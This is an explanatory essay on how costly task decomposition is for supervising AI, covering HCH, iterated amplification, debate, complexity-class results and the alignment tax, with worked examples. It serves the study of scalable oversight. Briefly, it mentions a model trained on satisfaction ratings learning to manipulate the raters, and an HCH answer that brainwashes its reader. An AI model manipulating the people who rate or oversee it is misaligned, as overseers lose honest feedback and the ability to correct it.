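# The computational cost of task decomposition and whether it can compete with end-to-end training

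## What decomposition costs and what it competes with

Task decomposition means answering a question by splitting it into simpler subquestions, answering each separately and combining the answers. In several AI safety proposals, people would use it to supervise AI systems as these take on work that no person can fully check. They would split each hard question repeatedly until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train a model on the quality of its final output without prescribing or checking the steps that lead to it. Decomposition usually takes more steps, sometimes vastly more, so a developer who adopts it may fall behind one who trains end to end.

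### One question, two levels down

An everyday example comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A city has two designs for a public transit system and wants to know which is better. Somebody who had to advise the city might split the question like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - Whose needs does each serve well or badly?
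    - How many passengers could each carry, and how many would come?
    - How fast and how reliable would each be?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What would each do to the streets and the landscape?
    - What would construction cost?
    - What would maintenance cost?
    - How should the city weigh money spent now against money spent later?
  - What could go wrong with each?

This is a decomposition tree. The original question is the root, and the questions that somebody answers without splitting them further are the leaves. Most of the entries on the lowest level here would split again, for instance into a comparison of waiting times or a search for similar projects and their prices. Somebody then has to combine the answers at each junction, from the leaves back up to the root. This takes value judgements as well as arithmetic, because whether a cheaper line that misses a poor district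 is better depends on what the city cares about.

Researchers decompose a task because a person can judge the pieces but not the whole. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge someone else's performance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start from the same difficulty in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help with oversight.

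End-to-end training on the transit question would need some measure of success. Developers could train a model to imitate people's verdicts on whole designs, but those verdicts may be poor. They could wait to see how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years. Or they could pick something quick to measure, such as reported satisfaction, and risk a model that learns to manipulate the people who do the reporting. The problem hardly arises in chess or Go, because the rules determine who has won. Christiano and colleagues accept that with a true external measure of quality nobody would need a human's decomposition, since an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. The competition between decomposition and end-to-end training is therefore most awkward where a measure of results is good enough to train on but misses part of what people want.

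### How fast a tree grows

Suppose that every question splits into *q* subquestions and that the splitting goes on for *d* levels below the root. The levels then hold 1, *q*, *q*², and so on up to *q*^*d* questions. Call the total *N*. Multiplying *N* by *q* shifts every term up one place, so subtracting *N* from *qN* leaves only *q*^(*d*+1) − 1, and

*N* = (*q*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*q* − 1).

| Width *q* | Questions at depth 2 | Questions at depth 5 | Questions at depth 10 |
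|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 5 | 31 | 3,906 | 12,207,031 |
| 10 | 111 | 111,111 | 11,111,111,111 |

Real trees are less regular than this, since some branches end early. The leaves make up about half of all the questions when the width is two, and nine in ten when it is ten.

How well decomposition scales depends on how the depth changes with the size of the problem, *n*, so a large number in the table does not by itself mean that it scales badly. Suppose we add up *n* numbers by splitting the list in half, adding each half the same way and summing the two results. Doubling the list adds one level, so a list of 1,024 numbers gives a tree of depth 10 with 2,047 questions, about two for each number. More generally, if each question splits into *q* parts, each 1/*b* of its size, the tree has about *n* raised to the power log *q* / log *b* leaves. Three parts of half the size give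 about *n*^1.58 leaves. The cost therefore grows polynomially, meaning like a fixed power of *n*.

In one of the test tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, by contrast, the cost of decomposition grows exponentially, like a constant raised to the power *n*. The task is to sum a function over every string of zeros and ones that fits a pattern with blanks in it. The decomposition fills the first blank with a zero, then with a one, and adds the two results. Each extra blank adds a level and doubles the number of leaves, so six blanks give 64 leaves and thirty would give more than a billion. At *n* = 50, *n*² is 2,500 and 2^*n* is about 1.1 quadrillion.

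### Hard problems and wasteful methods

Computer scientists sort problems by this kind of growth, and three of the resulting classes come up repeatedly in the theory of decomposition. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the gap with a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the map data could check the length of the route that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003, but researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that no shorter one existed. The conjecture that P is smaller than NP remains open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes it as often regarded as the most fundamental in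 the field.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Esolang's *List of complexity classes* gives the example of determining who wins a game of chess with a limited number of moves left. A computer can work through a tree one branch at a time, storing little more than the path from the root to the current question. A tree with exponentially many leaves therefore need not take much memory, though it will still take a great deal of time.

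Some problems, then, are expensive for everybody. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* traces to Alan Cobham, writing in 1965, the argument that difficulty of this kind belongs to the function itself. A fair measure of what decomposition costs has to leave that share out. Overhead does so by taking a ratio:

overhead = cost of the decomposed method / cost of the best direct method that reaches the same quality.

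A task that is exponentially hard for every method shows no overhead merely because its tree is large.

The permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, makes a good test case. To compute it, you multiply together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The obvious decomposition goes through each number in the first row and computes, in the same way, the permanent of the smaller grid left after removing that number's row and column. For a grid of ten rows, the resulting tree of subproblems has 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 leaves.

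Some of that computation is unavoidable for any method that uses only additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that no polynomial number of these operations is enough. The best known method takes roughly 2^*n* steps, or about a thousand for ten rows. The naive tree takes some 3,500 times as many because it keeps solving the same subquestions. The smaller grid that remains after a few choices depends only on which columns those choices have used up, and ten columns allow only 1,024 combinations. Recording the answers would avoid most of the overhead.

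Solving the pieces separately also wastes work. In the transit example, whoever estimates the construction costs and whoever estimates the disruption both have to study the route, and neither benefits from what the other notices. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than solving the problem as a whole.

The denominator of the ratio can also change without warning. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of simple conditions at once, that were faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed. The hypothesis was a standard assumption about how slow every such algorithm must be, and Aaronson now considers it refuted. A decomposition that seemed in September to use as little compute as any method could may have had a large overhead by November,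 even though its tree hadn't changed.

### Five budgets

So far, "cost" has meant the number of questions in the tree. In practice, decomposition uses at least five resources, and a method can use little of one but a prohibitive amount of another.

Human judgements are usually the scarcest resource, and one is needed each time a person splits a question, answers a leaf or combines answers. Developers run the model calls for training once, before anybody uses the system, but model calls in use recur with every question a customer asks. Elapsed time is measured separately from the number of calls because questions on the same level can often run in parallel. With enough machines, the tree of 111,111 questions in the table takes only five levels' worth of waiting on the way down and five on the way back. This advantage disappears if each subquestion depends on the answer to the one before. Decomposition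 can also reduce accuracy, because wrong subanswers can spoil the result. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent subanswers to be correct, and each has a 99% chance of being correct, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance of holding.

Experiments by Christiano and colleagues show that decomposition can affect supervision, computation and elapsed time very differently. They tested iterated amplification, which uses decomposition to produce training answers and then trains a single network to give such answers directly, a step called distillation. A short program stood in for the human expert on five small algorithmic tasks. It had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Computation per training question roughly doubled, but elapsed time stayed the same because a second machine prepared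 the data in parallel. Some accuracy was lost at each level, since a question at one depth is answered correctly only if several answers from the depth below are correct. The finished network answered questions without running a decomposition tree.

The overhead of that method could correctly be reported as either a large saving or a doubling. The saving also matters only to the extent that correct answers are hard to obtain. A computer could easily generate them for these toy tasks, but nobody has tens of millions of them for transit systems.

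Most attempts to make decomposition practical move work between these budgets. Distillation moves it from use to training. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge has less work because the debate follows a single path through the tree, but someone must first train the models to argue well.

### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

A safer method is competitive if it matches the alternatives in training cost and in the capability and running cost of the finished system. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats these as two requirements. A method is training-competitive if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that entire lead. It is performance-competitive if the resulting system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger requires both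 because a proposal to do nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help, since everyone else would carry on as before.

A method can be competitive to train without producing a system that performs competitively. Hubinger considers a version of amplification in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. In the limit, this leads to HCH, an imagined tree of people who consult further copies of the same arrangement. Hubinger thinks the training could well be competitive for tasks that consist mostly of thinking, though not for fine motor control. If some hard problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, the finished system will fall short even if its training was competitive. If suitably trained people can always break such problems into easier ones, it should do well. Running costs are best counted as part of performance,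 since a system that needs a million calls per answer will lose most of its customers to one that needs a single call.

The shortfall is also called the alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. ("Aligned" here means, roughly, acting as its developers and users intend.) The term is broader than overhead, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes financial and procedural burdens in it as well as technical ones. The tax can also be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers gave models a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of evaluations, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse but made those with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. However, a decomposition tree has much more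 overhead to make up for than a prompt, which adds almost none.

Developers under commercial pressure have a reason to avoid a high tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warned that techniques with a high tax might not be adopted, so it presented as good news that its own method needed little compute compared with the model's original training. Shah and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom on safety and prioritise measures that fit easily into the way developers already train models. A formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points in the same direction, though an abstract model is limited evidence. In it, selection favours full alignment when targeted rewards cover its cost, and a higher cost makes alignment harder to sustain.

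According to the EA Forum page, Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, for instance through persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce it. Which is realistic depends a good deal on how the overhead grows. A patient regulator, or a company with a comfortable lead, might accept a method that always doubles the compute required. Persuasion won't help much if the overhead grows exponentially with the size of the problem, because beyond a certain size nobody could pay for it even if they wanted to.

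## A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about decomposition that assumes an unlimited supply of people. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

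Each copy of Hugh receives a written question and returns a written answer. Before answering, he may think and ask the machine questions of his own. He doesn't remember earlier questions and cannot see what happens in other branches. The definition leaves open how long he may think and how long a message may be, so HCH is a family of arrangements. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, adds that time must stop for each person while he waits for an answer, because otherwise the copies below him would use up his hour.

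The definition doesn't guarantee that questions get easier at each level. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process could ever end, since a copy of Hugh will consult the machine whenever Hugh would. Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies who do no work. But he can also answer what he can and split the rest into simpler questions. It helps to note on each question how far the splitting has gone, and to let a copy reply that he made no progress.

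Without some such rule, HCH may not have a definite answer. Suppose every Hugh who is asked whether a theorem is true puts the same question to the machine and repeats its reply. Then "yes" at every level and "no" at every level both fit the definition. A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends. He said he wouldn't count on a method to find a good one unless somebody had ruled out the bad ones.

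If the questions eventually become simple enough to answer directly, the tree is finite. The same commenter proposed limits of one day's thinking per person, ten questions each and ten levels of people. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 = 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thinking, although it could take only ten days if everyone on a level worked at once. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Both views are intuitions, because nobody can run the experiment. Christiano's guess assumes that messages may contain pointers to other messages, and much smaller trees show the reason for this condition.

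### Halving a long computation

Suppose Hugh wants the result of a computation with *T* easy steps but has time for only one or two of them. The computation's state at a given moment is everything someone would need to resume it from there. If Hugh is adding up a long list, the state is the running total and his place in the list.

He first asks one copy what the state will be after *T*/2 steps, then asks a second copy to start from that state and go through the remaining *T*/2. Each copy splits his half in the same way, until a copy has only one step to carry out. As with adding up a list by halves, the tree has log₂ *T* levels and about 2*T* questions, so a computation of 1,048,576 steps needs 20 levels and 2,097,151 questions. If splitting a question takes about as much computation as carrying out a step, decomposition roughly doubles the total computation.

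Halving a computation lets people who each have very little time complete it, whatever its length, as long as a message can hold the state. It doesn't save elapsed time, because nobody can begin the second half until somebody has finished the first.

Christiano and colleagues used this decomposition for one of their five test tasks. The task has 64 items and a rule that sends each item to another, with no two going to the same place. The goal is to find where a given item ends up after *k* applications of the rule, for *k* below 64. The decomposition finds where the item is after half the applications and continues from there, adding one application if *k* is odd. The state is the item's current position, which fits easily into a message. For 63 applications, the full recursion looks up the rule 63 times, the same number as following the item one move at a time.

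Still, the paper describes direct recursion as inefficient for all five tasks, and a larger *k* shows how that can happen here. With 1,048,576 applications, the tree needs 1,048,576 lookups. Somebody who kept a list of all 64 destinations could use 64 lookups to work out where every item goes after two applications, then another 64 to work it out for four, and reach 1,048,576 in twenty rounds, or 1,280 lookups. The tree's lookups grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but its overhead is about 800 because the best direct method skips most of the steps. Hugh could do the same if his messages had room for the whole list.

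### One cell at a time

A tree can grow much faster when the state doesn't fit into a message. For example, say each cell in a row contains a 0 or a 1, and at every step its new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Hugh knows the rule and wants the value of one cell after 20 steps. Each question may name only one cell at one step, and each answer may give only one value.

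He has to ask three copies for the values of the cell and its neighbours after 19 steps. Each of them asks three more about step 18. After twenty levels, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 questions about the starting row, which anyone can look up.

Nearly all are repeats, because neighbouring cells have neighbours in common. Only three cells matter one step before the end, five matter two steps before, and 2*k* + 1 matter *k* steps before. Counting the original question, the number of distinct questions in the whole tree is

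1 + 3 + 5 + … + 41 = 21² = 441.

Only 41 of these concern the starting row, so the 3.5 billion leaf questions are the same 41 repeated. People ask for the starting value of the middle cell 377,379,369 times, once for each path that goes back twenty steps, moving left, right or straight at each one, and ends in the same column.

| Steps | Leaf questions | Distinct questions in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
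| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 | 36 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 121 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 441 |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10^19 | 1,681 |

If the copies share a notebook, where they record each answer and which they check before asking anything, they look up 41 starting values and apply the rule 400 times, the same as someone filling in the cells row by row. Without the notebook, they apply the rule at each of the tree's 1,743,392,200 junctions, so the overhead is a factor of about 4.4 million. The notebook, a technique programmers call memoisation, removes practically all of this overhead.

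Hugh's copies have no notebook in the basic version of HCH. Vaniver points out that they could prove the same lemma thousands of times, since a useful lemma comes up in many branches. A notebook would also help less with ordinary questions than with cells, because an entry like "Cell 7 after 12 steps" is easy to look up. In the transit example, "How disruptive would the tunnel be?" and "How long would the high street be closed?" require much of the same research but would be filed under different headings.

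Longer messages work too. If a message can hold 41 values, Hugh asks one copy for the three cells he needs, that copy asks another for five, and so on. The tree shrinks to a chain of 21 people, who together apply the rule the same 400 times. But one of them has to apply it 39 times and read 41 values. For a million steps, somebody would have to read about two million values, which is hardly possible in a day.

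Christiano's later version, strong HCH, deals with this through pointers, which are references that a recipient can follow. Hugh can send a copy a pointer to a row of two million cells, and the copy looks up only the three he needs. A pointer can also lead back to a copy who was consulted earlier and still has his notes. The version without pointers is called weak HCH.

### Why trees become exponentially large

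The whole problem in the cell example is repeated subquestions, and storing the answers solves it. A search is harder to shrink because its questions are different. Suppose Hugh has to find 40 yes-or-no decisions that together satisfy a long list of conditions. He asks one copy whether this is possible if the first decision is yes, and another whether it is possible if the first decision is no. Each copy splits the next decision the same way. The tree has 2^40 leaves, about 1.1 trillion, and each describes a different combination, so storing answers may save little. But if nobody knows a shortcut, a direct method has to do much the same search, so the overhead of decomposition can be small.

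Sometimes a decomposition misses a shortcut. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, discuss how to count the prime numbers below 2^*n*. Hugh could keep halving the range until each copy had one number to test. For *n* = 40 that again makes about 1.1 trillion leaves, and no number comes up twice. The best algorithm they cite needs only about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is about a million if we ignore smaller factors. The tree is about a million times larger than that because it tests every number individually, which mathematicians have learned to avoid.

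Trees also become exponentially large when their depth grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Halving the question at each level keeps a tree shallow, but if each question is only slightly easier than its parent, even two subquestions per person are too many. Vaniver's example of a good strategy was a proof in which Hugh sees that he could prove a conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and a copy of him working on A sees that he needs three more lemmas. If each lemma takes a third of the work of whatever it helps to prove, the tree grows only in proportion to the total work. But if the conjecture has a difficulty of 100 and each lemma's difficulty is one lower than that of whatever it helps to prove, the tree has 3^100 leaves, or about 5 × 10^47. Mathematicians usually can't tell in advance which kind of tree a proof will produce.

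The cell tree also has a depth problem, since twenty steps require twenty levels. Fixing this takes little computation only because so few of the questions are distinct.

### What the tree could solve in principle

To describe what HCH could do if its size were unlimited, complexity theorists replace Hugh with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems the whole tree can then solve. Irving and colleagues identify recursion of polynomial depth with PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

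The halving tree shows why such recursion reaches all of PSPACE. A computation with little memory can run for exponentially many steps, but its state fits in a message, and repeated halving reduces 2^60 steps to single steps in 60 levels. Recursion of this depth cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can evaluate the tree one branch at a time, using little memory. The same paper derives a matching theorem for debate.

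*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the approach to several proposals. Hubinger assumes that a person can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, that training can produce models of unlimited strength, and that the person can consult the model. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which an optimal model always answers correctly. The person needn't be able to verify the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than the paper shows.

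He first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE by using a chain of people who simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. Each person carries out one step, writes out the machine's new state and the whole tape, and asks the next person how the computation ends. Each person asks at most one question, but the chain is as long as the computation.

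*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up by Hubinger (2020), raised the result to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time with as much memory as it can fill in that time. The tape may now be far too long to fit in a message, so Hugh asks about one symbol at a time, much as in the cell example. To find out the machine's state and the symbol under its head at step *i*, he asks for the same information at step *i* − 1 and for the symbols to the left and right of the head. The messages stay short because even large numbers take few digits to write, and a trillion takes only 13.

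With pointers, Hubinger's proof holds for R, the class of all problems a computer can solve in finite time. The tape consists of linked pieces, so each person can change the symbol under the head and pass on a pointer without copying the rest. The following table also gives the number of people each strategy would need if everybody answered only once.

| Version and strategy | What a message holds | Class | People required |
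|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH, one step each | The whole tape | PSPACE | As many as there are steps, up to exponentially many |
| Weak HCH, one symbol per question | A time and a position | EXP | Up to doubly exponentially many |
| Strong HCH, one step each | Pointers to a tape of any length | R | As many as there are steps, with no limit that covers all of R |

"Doubly exponential" means that the exponent is itself exponential. In the EXP strategy, each additional step at least doubles the tree, and the number of steps can be exponential. In the cell example, the number of leaf questions after 1,024 steps is 3^1,024, which has 489 digits. Only 1,025² = 1,050,625 of the questions are distinct, and a laptop could fill in all the cells almost instantly. The most ambitious result for weak HCH thus relies on a strategy that is infeasible without a notebook to store answers for reuse.

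### Why expressing a solution is not affording it

Hubinger's definition requires the person's own work to stay polynomial but doesn't count the work needed to produce each of the model's answers. These theorems therefore don't show that HCH can do anything a powerful AI system can, or that oversight based on it could keep up.

A small PSPACE computation shows how much this leaves out. A 60-bit memory can store about seven letters, yet a machine with that much memory can pass through 2^60 states before it has to stop or repeat itself. The halving tree for such a computation is 60 levels deep, and its messages are short. At one second per leaf, the people at the bottom would need about 37 billion years of work between them. A processor running a billion steps per second would need 37 years. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only and don't expect practical machine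 learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Hubinger also said, in the discussion under his first post, that it is reasonable to read his proofs as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory.

Several readers of that post doubted that the analogy with human abilities holds even for easy problems. One said he could solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten conditions, although satisfiability is hard in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, whereas a person with a day to work has a fixed amount of time. Another reader pointed out that a problem can be in P even if nobody knows a good algorithm for it. For instance, engineers may not yet have a fast way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and an AI system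 might invent one.

That matters for the comparison with end-to-end training, because even an efficient decomposition can look wasteful next to a shortcut that nobody in the tree knows. Suppose each cell in the row becomes 1 whenever an odd number of the three old values were 1. After 16 steps, a cell depends on only three starting values, its own and those 16 places to either side. Every other starting cell influences it along an even number of routes, and these influences cancel. After 20 steps, nine starting values determine the result. Somebody who knew this would look up nine cells, whereas the copies with the notebook look up 41 and apply the rule 400 times.

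A network trained on starting rows and final values might or might not learn the pattern. Hugh's copies would benefit from it only if one of them noticed it and could tell the others. They could then ask about three cells 16 steps earlier and, for each of those, three cells another four steps back. The same people with the same rules would then need a tree of 13 questions instead of five billion. The class that HCH reaches doesn't determine which tree they would find. Decomposition is at a disadvantage when a direct method finds the answer with little computation and the people in the tree don't know how to do the same.

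### HCH as a target

Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", and called it the best he had despite plenty of problems. All of this would be a decisive objection if he had proposed to run the tree, but a definition can be useful even if nobody can carry it out. Nobody will ever write out all the digits of pi, but its definition lets us tell that 3.14 is closer than 3.2.

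For practical use, Christiano defines versions that rely on a real system. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Developers can watch a person working with a computer's help, but they have no examples of HCH's answers for an algorithm to learn from. Christiano expects this version to make worse predictions than an algorithm that predicts HCH directly, but to be easier to build. In another version, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, tries to produce answers that a person with the system's help will rate highly. A third version uses a prediction market.

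These versions replace most of the tree with a model, so developers no longer need a billion people. Christiano and colleagues carry out only one level of decomposition at a time during training. They write that, if all goes well, the finished agent approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the human expert.

The defence works against the complaint that nobody can employ that team, but Christiano left open whether the substitute can compete. By definition, none of his versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it is built on. He thought the version trained on ratings could probably match the algorithm it uses, and the other two probably couldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

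A model can replace the tree using less computation only if there is a shorter way to get the tree's answers. Repeated work is the easiest to eliminate, because a network that has learned a cell's value can supply it whenever it is needed, as the notebook does. But if a search problem has no shorter method, training cannot provide one, and the model will do worse than HCH on that problem.

One commenter on Hubinger's first post concluded from this that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, and an optimal model would solve problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal model. Arguments that such a model would be safe therefore don't show that the model developers actually train is safe. This reasoning assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. Another participant accepted the gist but thought it meant only that researchers also need guarantees that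 hold for imperfect models.

The approximation also has to stop after a finite number of training rounds. In Harth's account of the prediction-based version, developers first train a model to predict an unaided person, then train another to predict a person who can consult the first model, and so on. Each level takes another round of training, and reaching the version that Christiano defined would take infinitely many.

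## Iterated amplification: training a network to replace the tree

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, is meant to give a model the abilities of a deep decomposition tree without running the tree. After each round of training, the model can help answer harder questions, and it trains on those answers in the next round.

### One level at a time

The algorithm has an overseer, H, who knows how to split a question and what to do with the subanswers. The model, X, is the network that people will eventually use. A second network, H′, learns to imitate the overseer, because training takes far more examples than a person could work through. Four processes run in parallel:

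1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, reads X's answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions gives a final answer. The system records the whole exchange.
2. H′ trains on these records until it can predict which subquestions H will ask and what H will conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This time the system keeps only the original questions and the final answers.
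4. X trains on those pairs and learns to give the final answer immediately.

The first three processes carry out amplification, and the fourth is distillation. At the start, X answers at random and can't help H, so H gets only the easiest questions right. X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions, because X can answer their subquestions, and X learns those answers too. H′ has to keep training because the subanswers it receives change as X improves.

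Iterated amplification only ever runs one level of the tree. When H′ produces a subquestion, a single call to X answers it and replaces the whole branch below it, even if a person without X would have had to split the subquestion another ten times.

Automating the overseer alone would save much less. A tree of width 5 and depth 20 has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, leaves. If a network did 90% of the work on the leaves and people did the rest, people would still have to answer more than nine trillion questions. If the network did all of it, it would still need about 95 trillion calls to answer a single top-level question.

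Now suppose that developers train X in twenty rounds, each of which adds a level, and that a million questions per round are enough. Each question takes six calls, five to X for the subanswers and one to H′, if we count all of the overseer's decisions as one call. The total is

20 × 1,000,000 × 6 = 1.2 × 10^8 calls,

about 800,000 times fewer than the leaves of one tree. Afterwards, X answers each new question with a single call.

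| Depth (width 5) | Leaves of one tree | Calls to produce the training answers | Questions needed to recover that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 3 × 10^7 | about 9,600 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 6 × 10^7 | 7 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 1 |

For a shallow tree and a few hundred questions, running the tree would take less compute than training a network to replace it. At greater depths, training takes far less, because its compute grows linearly with depth while the tree's grows exponentially.

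This calculation leaves out the computation needed to train on the answers, which end-to-end training also requires. In the 2018 experiment, producing one answer took between three and ten calls to X and H′, and X then trained on that answer about ten times. Producing the answers and training on them took roughly equal amounts of computation, which is why computation per question doubled.

The calculation also assumes that a million questions are enough at every level. If each level needed five times as many as the one before, the growth would be exponential again. Whether that happens depends on how well X generalises from the answers it was trained on, which we can't determine by counting the questions in the tree.

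If X does generalise, even a very wasteful decomposition can be useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X working together perform 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn from them. If such gains compounded over twenty rounds and training preserved them, X would become about 6.7 times as good as it was at the start (1.1^20). Each training question would require ten subquestions per round, whereas a tree that achieved the same improvement without training would have 10^20 leaves.

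### The experiment of 2018

The researchers chose five tasks that a short program could split. In each, X received data, such as a list of connections in a network, and had to answer questions about it.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Decompositions it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many applications of a rule? | Go half the way, then the other half | 7,000 |
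| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables it mentions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings that fit a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
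| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again | 20,000 |

Problem size started at 8 and rose by one, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. A second network learned the same tasks by ordinary training on correct answers, also starting with small problems. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than the second network.

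Wildcard search shows how the levels build on each other. A function gives each of the 64 strings of six zeros and ones a value of −1, 0 or 1. X receives a list of the strings whose value isn't zero, for instance these eight:

- Value 1: 000100, 001110, 010101, 011111, 110000
- Value −1: 000111, 011100, 101010

H has to find the sum of the values of all sixteen strings that fit the pattern `0--1--`, where each dash is a blank. H asks X for the sums over `00-1--` and `01-1--`. In the first group, 000100 and 001110 contribute 1 each and 000111 contributes −1, so the correct subanswer is 1. In the second group, 010101 and 011111 contribute 1 each and 011100 contributes −1, so the correct subanswer is also 1. H adds the two and answers 2.

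Without X, H would have to continue until no blanks were left, which takes 16 lookups and 15 additions. With six blanks, it would take 64 lookups and 63 additions. No subquestion appears twice within one tree, so storing answers would not save any work if H had only one question to answer.

Training starts with patterns that have one blank. H can answer these without X, because the program can look up the value of any complete string. Once X has learned to answer them, H can combine two of X's answers to handle a pattern with two blanks, and so on. By the time H reaches six blanks, X can already answer questions with five, so H needs only two calls to X in place of the 126 questions below the root.

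X has to learn a method that works for any list, because it cannot memorise the sums. There are only 729 patterns, but the function changes from one list to the next, and there are 3^64, or about 3.4 × 10^30, possible functions.

That method can be better than H's. Somebody with the list could ignore the decomposition and add up whichever of the eight entries fit the pattern. This takes eight comparisons, even when the pattern is all blanks and the tree has 64 leaves. A network might do something similar by comparing every entry with the pattern at the same time. Christiano and colleagues don't say which method X learned, but they expect that a trained model may treat a problem as a whole and solve it quite differently from the overseer.

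They also avoided some repeated work by having X read the list once and reuse what it worked out for every question and subquestion about that list. This made training about ten times faster. In the transit example, this would be like letting the people who estimate costs and the people who estimate disruption share one study of the route.

Replacing tens of millions of correct answers with thousands of decompositions is impressive, but the rules behind those decompositions were very simple. The rule for wildcard search fits into a sentence, so it isn't surprising that H′ learned it from 10,000 examples. Christiano and colleagues argue that decomposing a task with X's help is always easier than solving it without that help, so the saving should carry over to realistic tasks. But it may be much smaller there. Someone who knows which questions to ask about a transit system, and how much weight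 to give each answer, already has much of a transit planner's expertise. The researchers expect to need many more examples for realistic tasks, and they say their experiment provides no evidence about whether people can decompose such tasks at all.

### What a network of fixed size can learn

A network performs a fixed amount of computation each time it produces a word or symbol. X had six layers for reading the data and three for answering, and each layer worked from the previous layer's output. This limited how many steps X could carry out in sequence, no matter how many questions it trained on.

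Permutation powering illustrates the limit. If a layer can do roughly one round of lookups, following an item through 63 applications one at a time would take 63 layers. But a layer can look up many items at once, so the network might keep a list of where all 64 items end up and repeatedly double the number of applications the list covers. Six doublings reach 64 applications, and X had enough layers for about six. A billion applications would take thirty doublings. H could split that question in half, but X wouldn't have enough layers to reproduce the answer, even with further amplification.

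Developers can use a larger network or let the model write out intermediate steps, as language models often do, but both increase the compute needed for every answer. Distillation can at best teach a network the part of the tree's behaviour that fits into it, so it cannot reproduce the unlimited tree of HCH with the compute of a small network.

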